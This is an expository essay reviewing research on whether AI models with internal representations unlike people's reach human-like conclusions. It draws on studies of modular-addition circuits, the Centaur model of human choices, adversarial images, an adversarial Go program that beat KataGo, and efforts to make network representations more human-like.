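They suspect that large language models have this problem. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but got the total wrong all three times for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4 answered both questions correctly. This could mean that it used a single mechanism for counting, or that it had been trained on enough examples to cover the gaps between separate mechanisms. In 2025, an OpenAI image generator could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's.

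These examples are suggestive at best. There were only three attempts at each task, and a model with a single mechanism for counting could still fail if it misread the question about birds. An image generator may also have been trained on too few pictures of apes' hands to draw them reliably, with or without an extra thumb.

### What the skull can and can't show

The skull experiment shows that two networks can produce the same output with very different internal organisation. It is weaker evidence that conventional training usually leads to disorder, because the trained network saw only one picture and received the right colour for every pixel, so it gained nothing by learning that skulls are symmetrical. Kumar and colleagues ask what would happen if a network had to draw two skulls, or eight, or trillions. At some point it might become simpler to represent symmetry once for all of them,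 but they haven't tested this.

The comparison also favoured the Picbreeder networks. People like symmetrical pictures, and Picbreeder's users could choose networks whose offspring were recognisable variations of the same picture. A network therefore had an advantage if a small change to it produced a wink rather than a smear. The test of individual weights measured something close to what the users had been selecting for, whereas gradient descent had rewarded only the right colours.

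Kumar and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that used the same evolutionary program to reproduce Picbreeder pictures without people choosing the parents. The resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the originals, which hints at the same disorder. So evolution alone doesn't explain why the skull network is orderly. Kumar and colleagues mostly attribute the order to searching without a fixed goal, but human taste explains it equally well. If human taste is the right explanation, the evolved network has separate parts for eyes and mouths because people kept choosing networks that had them.

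One could also object that the trained network might look orderly if one examined combinations of neurons instead of single ones. Kumar and colleagues tried this and still found disorder. They also changed many weights at once in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on how one views the neurons. The evolved skull still varied in meaningful ways, and the trained one still lost its structure. These results answer the objection well for the skull, but not for other networks.

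### Evidence from 2026

To find out whether a large model is fractured, researchers would need to check whether it uses the same mechanism for the same operation in different contexts. McCoy and colleagues' work on GPT-OSS doesn't settle this, because they fitted a separate formula for each task.

*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) provides evidence against the idea that entanglement is the default. If data depends on ten independent switches, a network could use a separate dimension for each of the 1,024 combinations of settings, or only ten dimensions, one per switch. Transformers trained on data from independent factors like these learned the compact representation, even when they had ample room for the larger one. When the factors weren't truly independent, the transformers first represented them as if they were, then added the missing detail later.

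This is encouraging, but it mainly concerns entanglement. A network could keep all ten switches separate and still have two redundant mechanisms for using one of them.

*Are UFOs Real?* (2026) accepts the diagnosis and proposes to address the problem by giving the network a second training goal, which is to keep its internal patterns regular, like those in the Picbreeder networks. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct patterns, measures this regularity. The method could also help test the hypothesis. If fractured representations do the harm that Kumar and colleagues expect, a large model trained this way should adapt better than an ordinary one with the same initial performance.

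### Adding numbers by rotating them

Arithmetic is a useful comparison because everyone agrees on the right answers and people know how they were taught to find them. Researchers often study modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because 13 − 12 = 1. With a modulus of 113, a person would normally work out 50 + 80 by adding to get 130, then subtracting 113 to get 17.

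Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer on this task with the modulus 113 and worked out how it found the answers. It converted each number into positions on several circles. On one of them, each step of 1 was a turn of 14/113 of a full circle, or about 44.6°. After removing full turns, the sum of 50 and 80 looks like this:

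| Number | Angle |
|---|---|
| 50 | 70.1° |
| 80 | 328.1° |
| Sum of the angles | 398.2°, which is the same as 38.2° |
| 17 | 38.2° |

The network doesn't need to subtract 113, because adding a full turn to an angle doesn't change its cosine. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of 370°, which has the same cosine as 10°.

The network stored each angle as a cosine and a sine, and combined them using a formula from school trigonometry:

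cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

For 50 and 80, this gives 0.34 × 0.85 − 0.94 × (−0.53), or about 0.79, which is the cosine of 38.2°. A matching formula gives the sine.

The network then gave every possible answer a score, which was highest when the answer's angle matched the sum. A wrong answer can be close to the right one on a single circle, so the network used five. Adding 1 to a number moves it 14/113 of a full turn around the first circle, and 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 around the others. If all five circles count equally, an answer's score is the sum of the cosines of its angle differences from the right answer. The right answer scores 5, because each difference is zero and the cosine of zero is 1. An answer that is wrong by one scores 0.71 − 0.37 − 0.65 − 0.69 − 0.97, or about −2.

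Nanda and colleagues confirmed this by removing frequencies from the network's calculation. The network did no better than chance without the five key frequencies, but did slightly better than before when they removed the other 95% of frequencies.

### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this method the clock and reported that similar networks used another, which they called the pizza. They worked with a modulus of 59. Their pizza networks also placed numbers on circles, but then found the point midway between the two numbers instead of adding their angles. A 12-hour clock with a radius of 1 shows how this can give the answer:

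| Hours to add | Answer | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 6 | 3 o'clock | 0.87 |
| 1 and 5 | 6 | 3 o'clock | 0.50 |
| 8 and 10 | 6 | 9 o'clock | 0.87 |
| 1 and 7 | 8 | none | 0 |
| 2 and 8 | 10 | none | 0 |

Every pair with the answer 6 has its midpoint on the line between 3 and 9 o'clock. Each answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on. The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is at the centre, where all the lines cross. The networks got around this by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

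According to Zhong and colleagues, a small design choice determined which method a network learned. The clock method has to multiply one input by another, which a standard attention layer can do. Networks whose attention layer gave both inputs equal weight learned the pizza method.

The later paper *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the two methods are more alike than this suggests, because both carry out one general strategy. Each circle narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the network picks the candidate that fits all the circles. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10.

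Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, analysed hundreds of trained networks, as well as examples that Zhong and colleagues had published, and found that the supposed clock networks also formed a disc of midpoints. They conclude that the pure clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. Another design, which receives the two numbers side by side instead of blending them, kept both angles, so its representation had the shape of a doughnut's surface. On a 12-hour clock, the disc puts the pair 1 and 7 in the same place as 2 and 8, while the doughnut keeps them apart. But the disc is a flattened version of the doughnut, so even these representations are related.

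Modular addition is therefore a weaker example of unrelated methods producing the same answers than it first seemed. Whether two networks have the same parts depends on how finely we compare them, because they can share a strategy but discard different details. None of the networks adds and subtracts as a person would on paper, but people do something similar when they use a clock face to work out when a meeting will end.

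### When the disorder was in the analysis

Networks that multiply with a modulus also reached the right answers, but they seemed to use every possible frequency at once, which suggested a messier method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they looked messy because researchers had analyzed them with a tool designed for addition.

With a modulus of 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3:

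| Power of 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder after dividing by 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

To multiply nonzero numbers modulo 7, we can write them as powers of 3 and add the exponents. The exponents for 2 and 6 are 2 and 3, which add up to 5, and 3^5 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7, just as 12 does. For 4 times 5, the exponents add up to 9, which wraps around to 3 because the remainders repeat every six steps, and 3^3 leaves a remainder of 6. Multiplication therefore works like addition on a six-hour clock. When the researchers ordered the numbers by exponent, they found that the network used only a few frequencies and that its neurons fell into clear groups.

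Someone who had seen only the first analysis might have called this network fractured. The result doesn't undermine the skull experiment, where changing the weights gave independent evidence of disorder. But nobody has an equally complete view of a large language model, so what looks like a jumble in one might prove orderly under a different description.

### How language models add

Language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) tested three fairly small models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

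All three represented a number by its position along a line and on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line and a circle together make a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. In 36 + 59, for example, 6 and 9 make 15, which wraps around to 5 on the circle of 10. On the circle of 2, an even number plus an odd number is odd. On the circle of 100, the sum is 95. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that decimal digits are also circular, since each returns to 0 after 9.

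They checked that GPT-J used this structure by giving it one sum and inserting the representation of a number from another. Inserting a helix they had fitted to the model's vectors moved its output towards the second sum's answer about 86% as strongly as inserting the real vector did. For some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, the helix did worse than a general-purpose summary of the vector, so the models probably represent numbers in other ways too.

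The researchers couldn't isolate the step that combines two helices into a third, and they say rotation may be one of several methods the models use. An earlier team concluded that the same three models relied on many rules of thumb, each carried out by particular neurons, instead of a single algorithm. The two descriptions may be compatible, since a neuron that responds to one part of the circle of 10 will look like a rule about last digits.

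Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. It used two parallel paths. One produced a rough estimate near 92, and the other computed the last digit, 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

Yet when Anthropic's researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, write down 5 and carry the 1. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations but had to develop its own way of doing it. Because the school method is a correct way to add, it is easy to mistake for what the model did. The researchers acknowledge that their analysis captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so it might have missed a path that carries the 1. But the paths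 they found are enough to produce the answer without carrying.

The two methods would produce different errors. A person who forgets to carry the 1 will get 85, which is too low. A system that combines an estimate with a last digit will be ten too high or ten too low if its estimate is poor. So a machine that reached human conclusions this way might not make human errors.

Kumar and colleagues cite this addition as a sign of fractured representations, but the two paths do different jobs rather than duplicating each other. The model also seems to reuse one of them. The part that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active when the model predicted the year of a journal article from its volume number. The journal's numbering counted from 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When researchers replaced this part with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted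 year changed to 1998. At least in this case, the model used one mechanism in two very different contexts, as a unified representation should.

### Agreement on every input and agreement on tested inputs

If two systems give the same output for every possible input, differences in their parts can't lead them to different conclusions, even in edge cases, since those are inputs too. For addition modulo 113, there are only 12,769 pairs of numbers, so a researcher can check them all. Two networks that get every pair right will always give the same sums, however they compute them internally.

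Two systems that give the same answers may still respond differently to change. Suppose every answer now has to be five higher. In a network that rotates numbers, turning each of its circles by five more steps would correct every answer at once. A stored table like Block's would be practical for 12,769 sums, but we would have to replace every entry. A few examples of the new rule might be enough to retrain the network, while each example would correct only one entry in the table.

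Zhong and colleagues found a difference of this kind when they cut their networks down to three circles each. The clock network still got every sum right, but the pizza network's accuracy fell to 91.4%. With only one circle, the pizza network failed completely on pairs that were certain distances apart, whereas the clock network's accuracy didn't depend on the distance. So even if both used the same basic method, as Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue, they didn't withstand damage equally well.

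Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, argues in mathematical terms that different internal mechanisms can match in everything an observer sees, even when the observer intervenes from outside, but still give different results when someone edits the mechanisms themselves. Thomas also argues that training for accuracy alone doesn't determine which of these mechanisms a system learns, and that fractured representations are a result. Thomas leaves experiments to later work.

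Whether two networks match on every input depends partly on which inputs we choose to count. The two skull networks match on the pixels in the picture, but both also accept coordinates beyond its edge. The second network's training did not cover those coordinates, so the networks' outputs would probably differ there.

Agreement on tested inputs is much weaker evidence. Nanda and colleagues trained their network on 30% of the pairs, or about 3,800. It soon answered all of these correctly by memorising them, but did badly on the other 8,900 or so. It took about 10,000 passes through the training data to get nearly all the others right as well. Testing only on the training pairs would not have distinguished the early network, which had memorised its answers, from the later one, which worked them out by rotation.

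Tests of language models are always limited in this way. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of 20 words. Most are nonsense, but there are still far too many sensible ones to check. Even if two models, or a model and a person, give the same answers to every prompt tested, nearly all possible prompts remain untested, and different internal parts could lead to different answers on some of them.

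## Whether different parts lead to different conclusions in unusual cases

If human-like reasoning needs human-like components, a machine with different components should disagree with people where examples are sparse. The skull experiment couldn't show this, because it compared two networks only with each other and only inside the frame of one picture. Researchers have tested other systems, including a language model trained specifically to behave like people, on unusual cases.

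### A model trained on ten million human choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, wrote out 160 psychology experiments as plain text, including what each participant saw and chose. The collection contains about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. The researchers then trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to predict the choices and called the result Centaur. The training left Llama's own weights unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the total, so most of Centaur's concepts probably come from Llama.

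The researchers tested Centaur on the 10% of participants they had kept out of training. They scored each prediction as minus the natural logarithm of the probability Centaur gave to the person's choice. Lower scores are better, and the last column shows the constant probability that would give the same average score.

| Predictor | Average score | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.44 | 64% |
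| Psychologists' specialised models | 0.56 | 57% |
| Llama without the extra training | 0.58 | 56% |

Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also predicted people's choices well when the details of a game changed. After training on a game about spaceships looking for treasure, it still predicted choices when the game was about magic carpets. It also predicted choices among three slot machines, though it had trained only on games with two or with more than three.

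The researchers deliberately left logical reasoning out of the training data. On questions based on a law school entrance exam, Centaur scored 1.65 and Llama 1.92, which correspond to probabilities of 19% and 15% for the answers people chose. Such questions usually have five options. If these did, giving every option a 20% chance would have predicted people's answers slightly better than Centaur did. So Centaur improved on Llama, but this is weak evidence that it captured how people reason about logic.

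### Removing the instructions

A model can predict people's choices without representing the task they are doing. Suppose someone repeats their previous choice 80% of the time. A rule that always gives repetition a probability of 80% scores −(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2), or 0.50. The rule contains no information about slot machines or spaceships. Its score is better than the specialised models' average, though that average covers many different tasks.

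Xie and Zhu (2025) found in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that much of Centaur's advantage came from patterns like this in people's earlier choices. Centaur beat the specialised models even when the text described no task, but did worse than them on some tasks when the earlier choices were missing.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, went further on the four tasks where Centaur had done best. They tried three changes:

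- They removed the instructions but kept the account of each trial.
- They removed everything except the choices themselves.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J every time, whatever else the text contained.

Centaur still beat the specialised models on two of the four tasks when it was given only the choices, and on all four when it was given no instructions or the misleading instruction. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't really understand instructions.

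The test with the letter J is weaker evidence against Centaur than it seems. Centaur is meant to predict what a participant did, and a participant who has been choosing other letters is probably ignoring the instruction. The test with only the choices is stronger evidence. However, all three changes made Centaur's predictions significantly worse on every task, so it must have been using some of the information that Liu and Ding removed.

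*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) selectively removed instructions, stimuli, feedback and past choices from the text of 32 experiments. Models trained in Centaur's way used different information in different tasks, which would be surprising if they relied only on a shortcut. In the same paper, a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match one with 70 billion on new participants in familiar experiments, but larger models did better on unfamiliar experiments. Success with familiar experiments is therefore a poor guide to how a model will handle unusual ones.

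### Predicting a person and acting like one

Centaur predicts a person's next choice using what the person has done so far. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) tested how it behaves when given its own earlier choices instead.

In one game, one slot machine pays out 80% of the time and another 20%, until the odds swap without warning after 50 trials. People usually notice and switch machines within several trials. Centaur tended only weakly to switch, and in some runs it stayed with the first machine to the end. Ordinary Llama predicted individual choices less well than Centaur but switched more convincingly. The comparison data for this game came from a standard mathematical model of learning, not from people.

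Centaur differed from people on two other tasks for which human data were available. People explore unfamiliar slot machines more when they have six choices left than when they have one, because they have time to use what they learn. Centaur did not show this effect when it acted alone. Binz and colleagues had reported that its winnings and level of exploration on the same task were similar to people's, so the disagreement may depend on which aspects of behaviour one measures. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in the training data, players must discover a sorting rule and notice when it changes. Centaur kept using old rules and abandoned correct ones much more often than people do.

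Other critics asked Centaur to do things that people can't. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues (2025) argue that the model lacks the most basic limits of human thought. Cathleen O'Grady's news story *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025) reports that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people usually manage about seven, and that it would respond in one millisecond if told to.

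The digit test shows how a difference in internal design can produce a difference in behaviour. A language model can access the whole text, while a person who hears a list has to remember it. But a person could also repeat 256 digits while looking at a printed list. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, point out that nobody had given human participants the text-only experiments that Centaur received. Without that comparison, it is hard to know how much of the difference comes from internal design and how much from the format.

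*Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026), by the same group, argues that Centaur has only ever done one task, continuing a story about someone in an experiment, and that none of the 12,720 possible pairs of experiments therefore involves two different tasks for Centaur. This seems too quick, because one could equally describe a person who answers 160 questionnaires as doing a single task, ticking boxes. The interesting question is whether the processes that lead to the ticks differ.

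Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, found that language models with no special training on a well-known decision task could predict people's choices about as well as Centaur when given a description of the task. Such models could also match human brain activity to a high degree. Binz and colleagues had reported that their training made Centaur's internal states better predictors of brain activity. If models without that training do similarly well, neither Centaur's accuracy in predicting choices nor its match to brain activity is much evidence that it reaches its predictions the way people reach their choices.

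### A partial reply

Live Science asked Centaur's developers about Liu and Ding's findings for its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, but they did not respond. Binz had already told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur didn't yet provide a new theory of the mind.

The closest thing to a reply is *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, published in September 2026 by Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, a team that included some of Centaur's authors and one of Namazova's co-authors. They accept that Centaur differs from people in some respects, and ask whether it is still useful for finding theories about people. In their automated search, AI agents proposed theories of how people choose between two products, designed experiments to distinguish the theories, and ran those experiments on Centaur instead of on people.

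They then tested the two surviving theories on ten human experiments. The better one missed the proportion of people choosing each product by about 14 percentage points on average (the square root of its mean squared error, 0.021). A classic theory, in which people decide by the most reliable feature that distinguishes the products, missed by about 33 points. Theories that the same search found using human participants missed by about 13 points, but they were derived from those same ten experiments.

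Jagadish and colleagues say this is because the search needs Centaur to be right only about the differences between competing theories. They also chose a task close to Centaur's training data, with no feedback and no connection between trials, which avoids the weaknesses Namazova and colleagues had found. They recommend switching to human participants when experiments move further from the training data.

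Centaur therefore resembles people in many familiar cases and differs from them in some unusual ones, as we would expect if the argument for shared components were right. But its training alone could explain this. Even a system with entirely human concepts might learn to rely on earlier choices if its trainers rewarded it only for predicting the next one.

### Pictures that only machines misread

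The link between components and conclusions is clearer in image classifiers. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues took a photograph that a network classified as a panda with 57.7% confidence and changed each pixel by an amount too small for people to notice. The network then classified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Researchers call such pictures adversarial images.

One explanation is that classifiers use features that people don't. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues tested it in 2019 with an ingenious experiment:

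1. They took a photograph of, say, a dog, and altered it imperceptibly until a network classified it as a cat.
2. They labelled the altered picture "cat", although it still looked like a dog to any person.
3. They built a whole training set of such pictures and trained a new network on it.
4. They tested the new network on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

A person who learned from the altered pictures would conclude that "cat" means dog. The new network instead classified between 44% and 63% of the ordinary photographs correctly, depending on how the researchers had chosen the false labels. Guessing among the ten categories would give 10%. So the invisible alterations contained real information about cats that the network could use but people couldn't. The network's concepts included features that people can't see, and when those conflicted with the visible features, the network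 reached a different conclusion than a person would.

Classifiers also weigh familiar features differently than people do. In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People identified the pictures by shape about 96% of the time, and a standard network only 22%. By 2023, a much larger vision network from Google went by shape 87% of the time, though nobody had given it a list of human features. This kind of difference can therefore shrink with scale and better training.

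Adversarial images can influence people too. In a 2023 study by Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues, people compared two subtly altered versions of a picture and said which looked more like a cat. Slightly more than half the time, they chose the version altered to make a machine classify it as a cat. People can evidently detect some of the features that mislead machines, but they give those features far less weight than machines do.

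### How amateurs beat a superhuman Go program

By 2022, the best Go programs had been stronger than any human for years. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program to find weaknesses in one of them, KataGo. This adversarial program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although ordinary amateurs could easily beat the adversarial program.

The attacking program's main trick was to let KataGo form a ring of stones around a small group and then surround the ring. KataGo played on as though the ring were safe until it was too late to save it. Amateurs can see such a threat coming. In 2023, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked with the researchers, used the trick to beat a KataGo-based program in 14 of 15 games without computer help during play.

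KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested that the network may judge whether a connected group is safe by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring, the information could travel round and reinforce itself, so that the network counts the same escape route more than once. A person tracing the ring would notice when they got back to the start. This is still a hypothesis, but it would explain how a method that works in millions of games could fail on one rare shape.

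In 2024, members of the same research group tested three ways to fix the weakness. The first was a version of KataGo that its developer had trained on positions from the attack. For the second, the researchers ran repeated rounds of attack and retraining. For the third, they built a program with a different kind of network, a vision transformer. New attackers still won between 78% and 91% of their games against the three. Since the transformer had the same weakness, the original network's design can't be the whole explanation. All of these programs learned mainly by playing against themselves, and they may rarely have seen the kinds of positions the attackers used.

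### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler described how planets move, and Isaac Newton later explained the movement with a force that applies to everything:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

The force between two bodies depends on their masses, m₁ and m₂, and the distance r between them. G is a constant. In 2025, Keyon Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that could predict orbits had learned anything like this law. They trained a transformer on millions of simulated solar systems, and it predicted planets' future positions almost perfectly.

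The researchers then gave the network a little extra training to report the force on each planet. If it had already represented forces, this should have been easy and its answers should have followed Newton's formula, but the answers were poor. When the researchers searched for the simplest formula that fitted them, they got a different nonsensical formula for each sample of solar systems.

The network had presumably learned to continue curves. That works for an undisturbed planet, but it can't be used to predict how a passing star would change the orbit, as Newton's law can. Two learners that make the same predictions for every familiar orbit can therefore reach different conclusions about a new question because they represent different things.

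Most people can't derive Newton's law from a list of positions either, and it took astronomers centuries, so the comparison with people needs care. Vafa and colleagues also didn't show that this failure is inevitable. In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Ziming Liu and colleagues made three changes to the network and its training. Treating positions as continuous quantities and adding noise to the training data allowed the network to fit proper ellipses. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it could no longer rely on the shape of the whole curve, and it developed internal representations of forces. This is useful evidence because the planets' behaviour stayed the same while the researchers changed how the network could learn it.

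### Exams designed for human misunderstandings

A short exam can test whether a student understands a concept because people misunderstand it in only a few ways. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis et al., 2025) makes this argument precise.

A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that years ending in 00 must be divisible by 400. If the only mistakes people ever made were forgetting the exception and thinking that no year ending in 00 counts, two questions would be enough to identify everyone who understands the rule.

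| Rule in the reader's head | 1900 | 2000 | 2200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rule | no | yes | no |
| Every year that divides by 4 | yes | yes | yes |
| No year ending in 00 | no | no | no |
| Years ending in 00 must divide by 200 | no | yes | yes |

By assumption, no person would ever adopt the last rule. A machine that adopted it would get full marks on the exam and then get 2200 wrong. In general, an exam built for people is valid for a machine only if the machine's possible misunderstandings are the same as people's.

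Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven language models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94% of the time. A person who can define a rhyme scheme correctly can normally use it. But even after defining a concept correctly, the models made many mistakes in recognising examples of it, and they failed about 40% of the time when producing examples or editing them as instructed. In one case, GPT-4o explained a rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly judged that the word didn't rhyme.

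Newer models have replaced all seven, so the failure rates are probably out of date. The argument about exams still applies, because it covers any machine whose mistakes might differ from ours, whether or not its components do. A machine with the right concept might fail to use it when writing a poem, just as a system with systematic representations can fail a fair test of systematicity.

### Where people and models make the same mistakes

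Language models often make the same logical errors as people, so different parts don't always lead to different mistakes. For example, people often accept invalid arguments because they believe the conclusion. One such argument is "All flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers." The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, since the first two statements would also be true if roses were trees.

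Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found the same tendency in language models, in work released in 2022 and published in 2024. The models also tended to be less certain about problems that people took longer to answer. This pattern is better evidence of similar reasoning than matching scores would be, although the models could have learned our habits of argument from human writing.

A match in one part of a task doesn't guarantee a match in the rest. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) used a game in which the player presses buttons to gather evidence before making a choice. When language models reasoned step by step, how they drew conclusions from the evidence became strikingly human-like, but how they chose which evidence to gather improved only modestly. Such a model might agree with a person when given the facts but disagree when it has to find them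 itself.

### Why these comparisons can't settle the matter

In each of these cases, the machine differs from people in its training as well as its parts. KataGo learned from games against itself, classifiers learned from labelled photographs, and the orbit network saw only positions. People have bodies, teachers and other goals when they learn about the same things. A child who had learned about cats only from labelled photographs might also rely on unusual features.

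Ilyas and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of different parts, because they controlled which features the training pictures contained. To test this for concepts in general, researchers need to make a network's internal organisation more human-like while changing as little else as possible, and see whether its conclusions in unusual cases change.

### Making a network's similarities more human

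The most ambitious attempt is AligNet, which Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) describe in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*. The work appeared in *Nature* in November 2025. They noticed that vision networks usually represent fine distinctions well, such as those between breeds of dog, but represent broad ones poorly. For example, one network placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because of their colour, texture or background. Their method has four steps:

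1. Take a large vision network and adjust its vectors until they predict which of three pictures people will choose as the odd one out, and how uncertain people are. This network becomes the teacher.
2. Use the teacher's vectors to sort the photographs in a large collection, ImageNet, into groups.
3. Draw many trios of photographs using these groups, and record how likely each photograph is to be the odd one out according to the teacher.
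4. Train other vision networks, called students, to produce the same probabilities.

A simplified example shows how the last step works. Suppose the teacher gives a lizard and a dog a similarity of 2, the lizard and a fern 1, and the dog and the fern 0. The probability that the fern is the odd one out is e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰), or 66.5%. The same calculation gives 24.5% for the dog and 9% for the lizard. A student that thinks the lizard is more like the fern has the first two probabilities the wrong way round. The training penalises the difference:

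penalty = sum of p × ln(p / q)

Here p is the teacher's probability for each picture and q is the student's. The penalty starts at about 0.42 and falls to zero as the student moves the lizard towards the dog.

The researchers tested the student networks on new judgments from about 500 people, according to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking* (2025). The table shows how often the networks chose the same odd one out as most people. Random guessing would match 33% of the time.

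| Type of comparison | Before | After | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different things | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Things in the same category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |

The students could score higher than the rate at which people agree with each other because the test compared them with the majority's answer, and individual people often disagree with the majority. The students also became uncertain about the trios that people took longer to judge. When a student disagreed with a comparison network that hadn't received this training, every participant sided with the student more often. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's leading model at the time, did about as well as the better networks without this training and clearly worse than the students.

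The changes also helped with tasks unrelated to choosing the odd one out. When the networks learned new categories from a single labelled picture each, the training improved accuracy in 32 of 40 comparisons. In one case, accuracy on pet breeds rose to 2.7 times its previous level. Accuracy also improved when the test pictures showed different subtypes from the training pictures, as if one learned about dogs from terriers and then had to recognise poodles. On natural photographs that people recognise but networks tend to misclassify, it rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

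This is the best evidence that a more human-like organisation changes what a network concludes in unfamiliar cases. The networks started with the same weights and differed afterwards only because of the extra training. But that training also gave them new information about which things belong together, and the later tests used categories that people had defined. A network that has learned that lizards belong with dogs should learn the human category ANIMAL more easily, whatever its components are.

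AligNet also uses only similarities, so a student model could match its teacher exactly while using rotated dimensions that no person would recognise. The experiment is therefore evidence that grouping things as people do matters, but it doesn't show whether the underlying components have to match people's too.

### Networks unlike people can learn well too

In 2023, Ilia Sucholutsky and Thomas Griffiths predicted that the networks most and least like people would learn better from a few examples than those in the middle. They tested 491 vision networks and found this U-shaped relationship, so resembling people more did not always help a network learn.

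A simple case shows how a U-shape could arise. Imagine a teacher who answers yes-or-no questions about which things are alike, and a learner who would agree with the teacher on a fraction p of them. The information that one set of answers gives about the other, in bits per question, is

1 + p × log₂ p + (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

| Agreement (p) | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
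| Information in bits | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.53 |

A learner who nearly always disagrees with the teacher can do as well as one who nearly always agrees, by reversing the teacher's answers. At 50% agreement, the teacher's answers give no information about the learner's. Real networks are unlikely to reverse human judgments this consistently, so this example is more useful for illustrating the shape of the curve than for explaining the results.

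Sucholutsky and Griffiths also found that the networks most like people were more robust to misleading natural pictures and to changes in the type of picture. They concluded that similarity to people is often sufficient for learning efficiently and generalising well, but not necessary. This counts against the view that human-like parts are needed for competence. It counts less against the view that they are needed for human-like reasoning, because a network can be accurate in new cases without making the mistakes people make or generalising for the same reasons.

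Studdiford and colleagues compared language models' scores on standard tests with how closely the models' concepts matched people's. Scores on some reasoning tests tracked this match better than scores on others, but none fully accounted for it. A high score on such a test is therefore an unreliable sign that a model organises concepts as people do.

### Better vision models that became less like the brain

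In 2023, Drew Linsley and colleagues reported that as vision networks' accuracy on ImageNet continued to rise, the networks became worse at predicting the activity of neurons in monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, a part of the brain that helps to recognise objects. Maps of the neurons' activity showed that the networks and the neurons relied on different parts of the picture, and that the difference was growing. The finding reversed a trend that had held for years, in which more accurate networks also tended to be better at predicting these neurons' activity. Many researchers had taken that trend to mean that getting better at recognising objects was making networks more like brains.

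This counts against the idea that all capable learners end up with similar parts, at least for networks that learn to label photographs. It may also reflect a limit of that task. Once a network can recognise nearly everything the way people do, it can gain the last few points of accuracy only from cues people don't use, such as the faint regularities that Ilyas and colleagues found.

Linsley and colleagues then trained networks with a method that rewards attending to the parts of a picture that people find important, such as a dog's face instead of the grass behind it. These networks predicted the neurons' responses better without the usual loss of accuracy. So a network can be accurate and also predict neurons well, but training for accuracy alone may not produce both.

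## How much disagreement in unusual cases is acceptable

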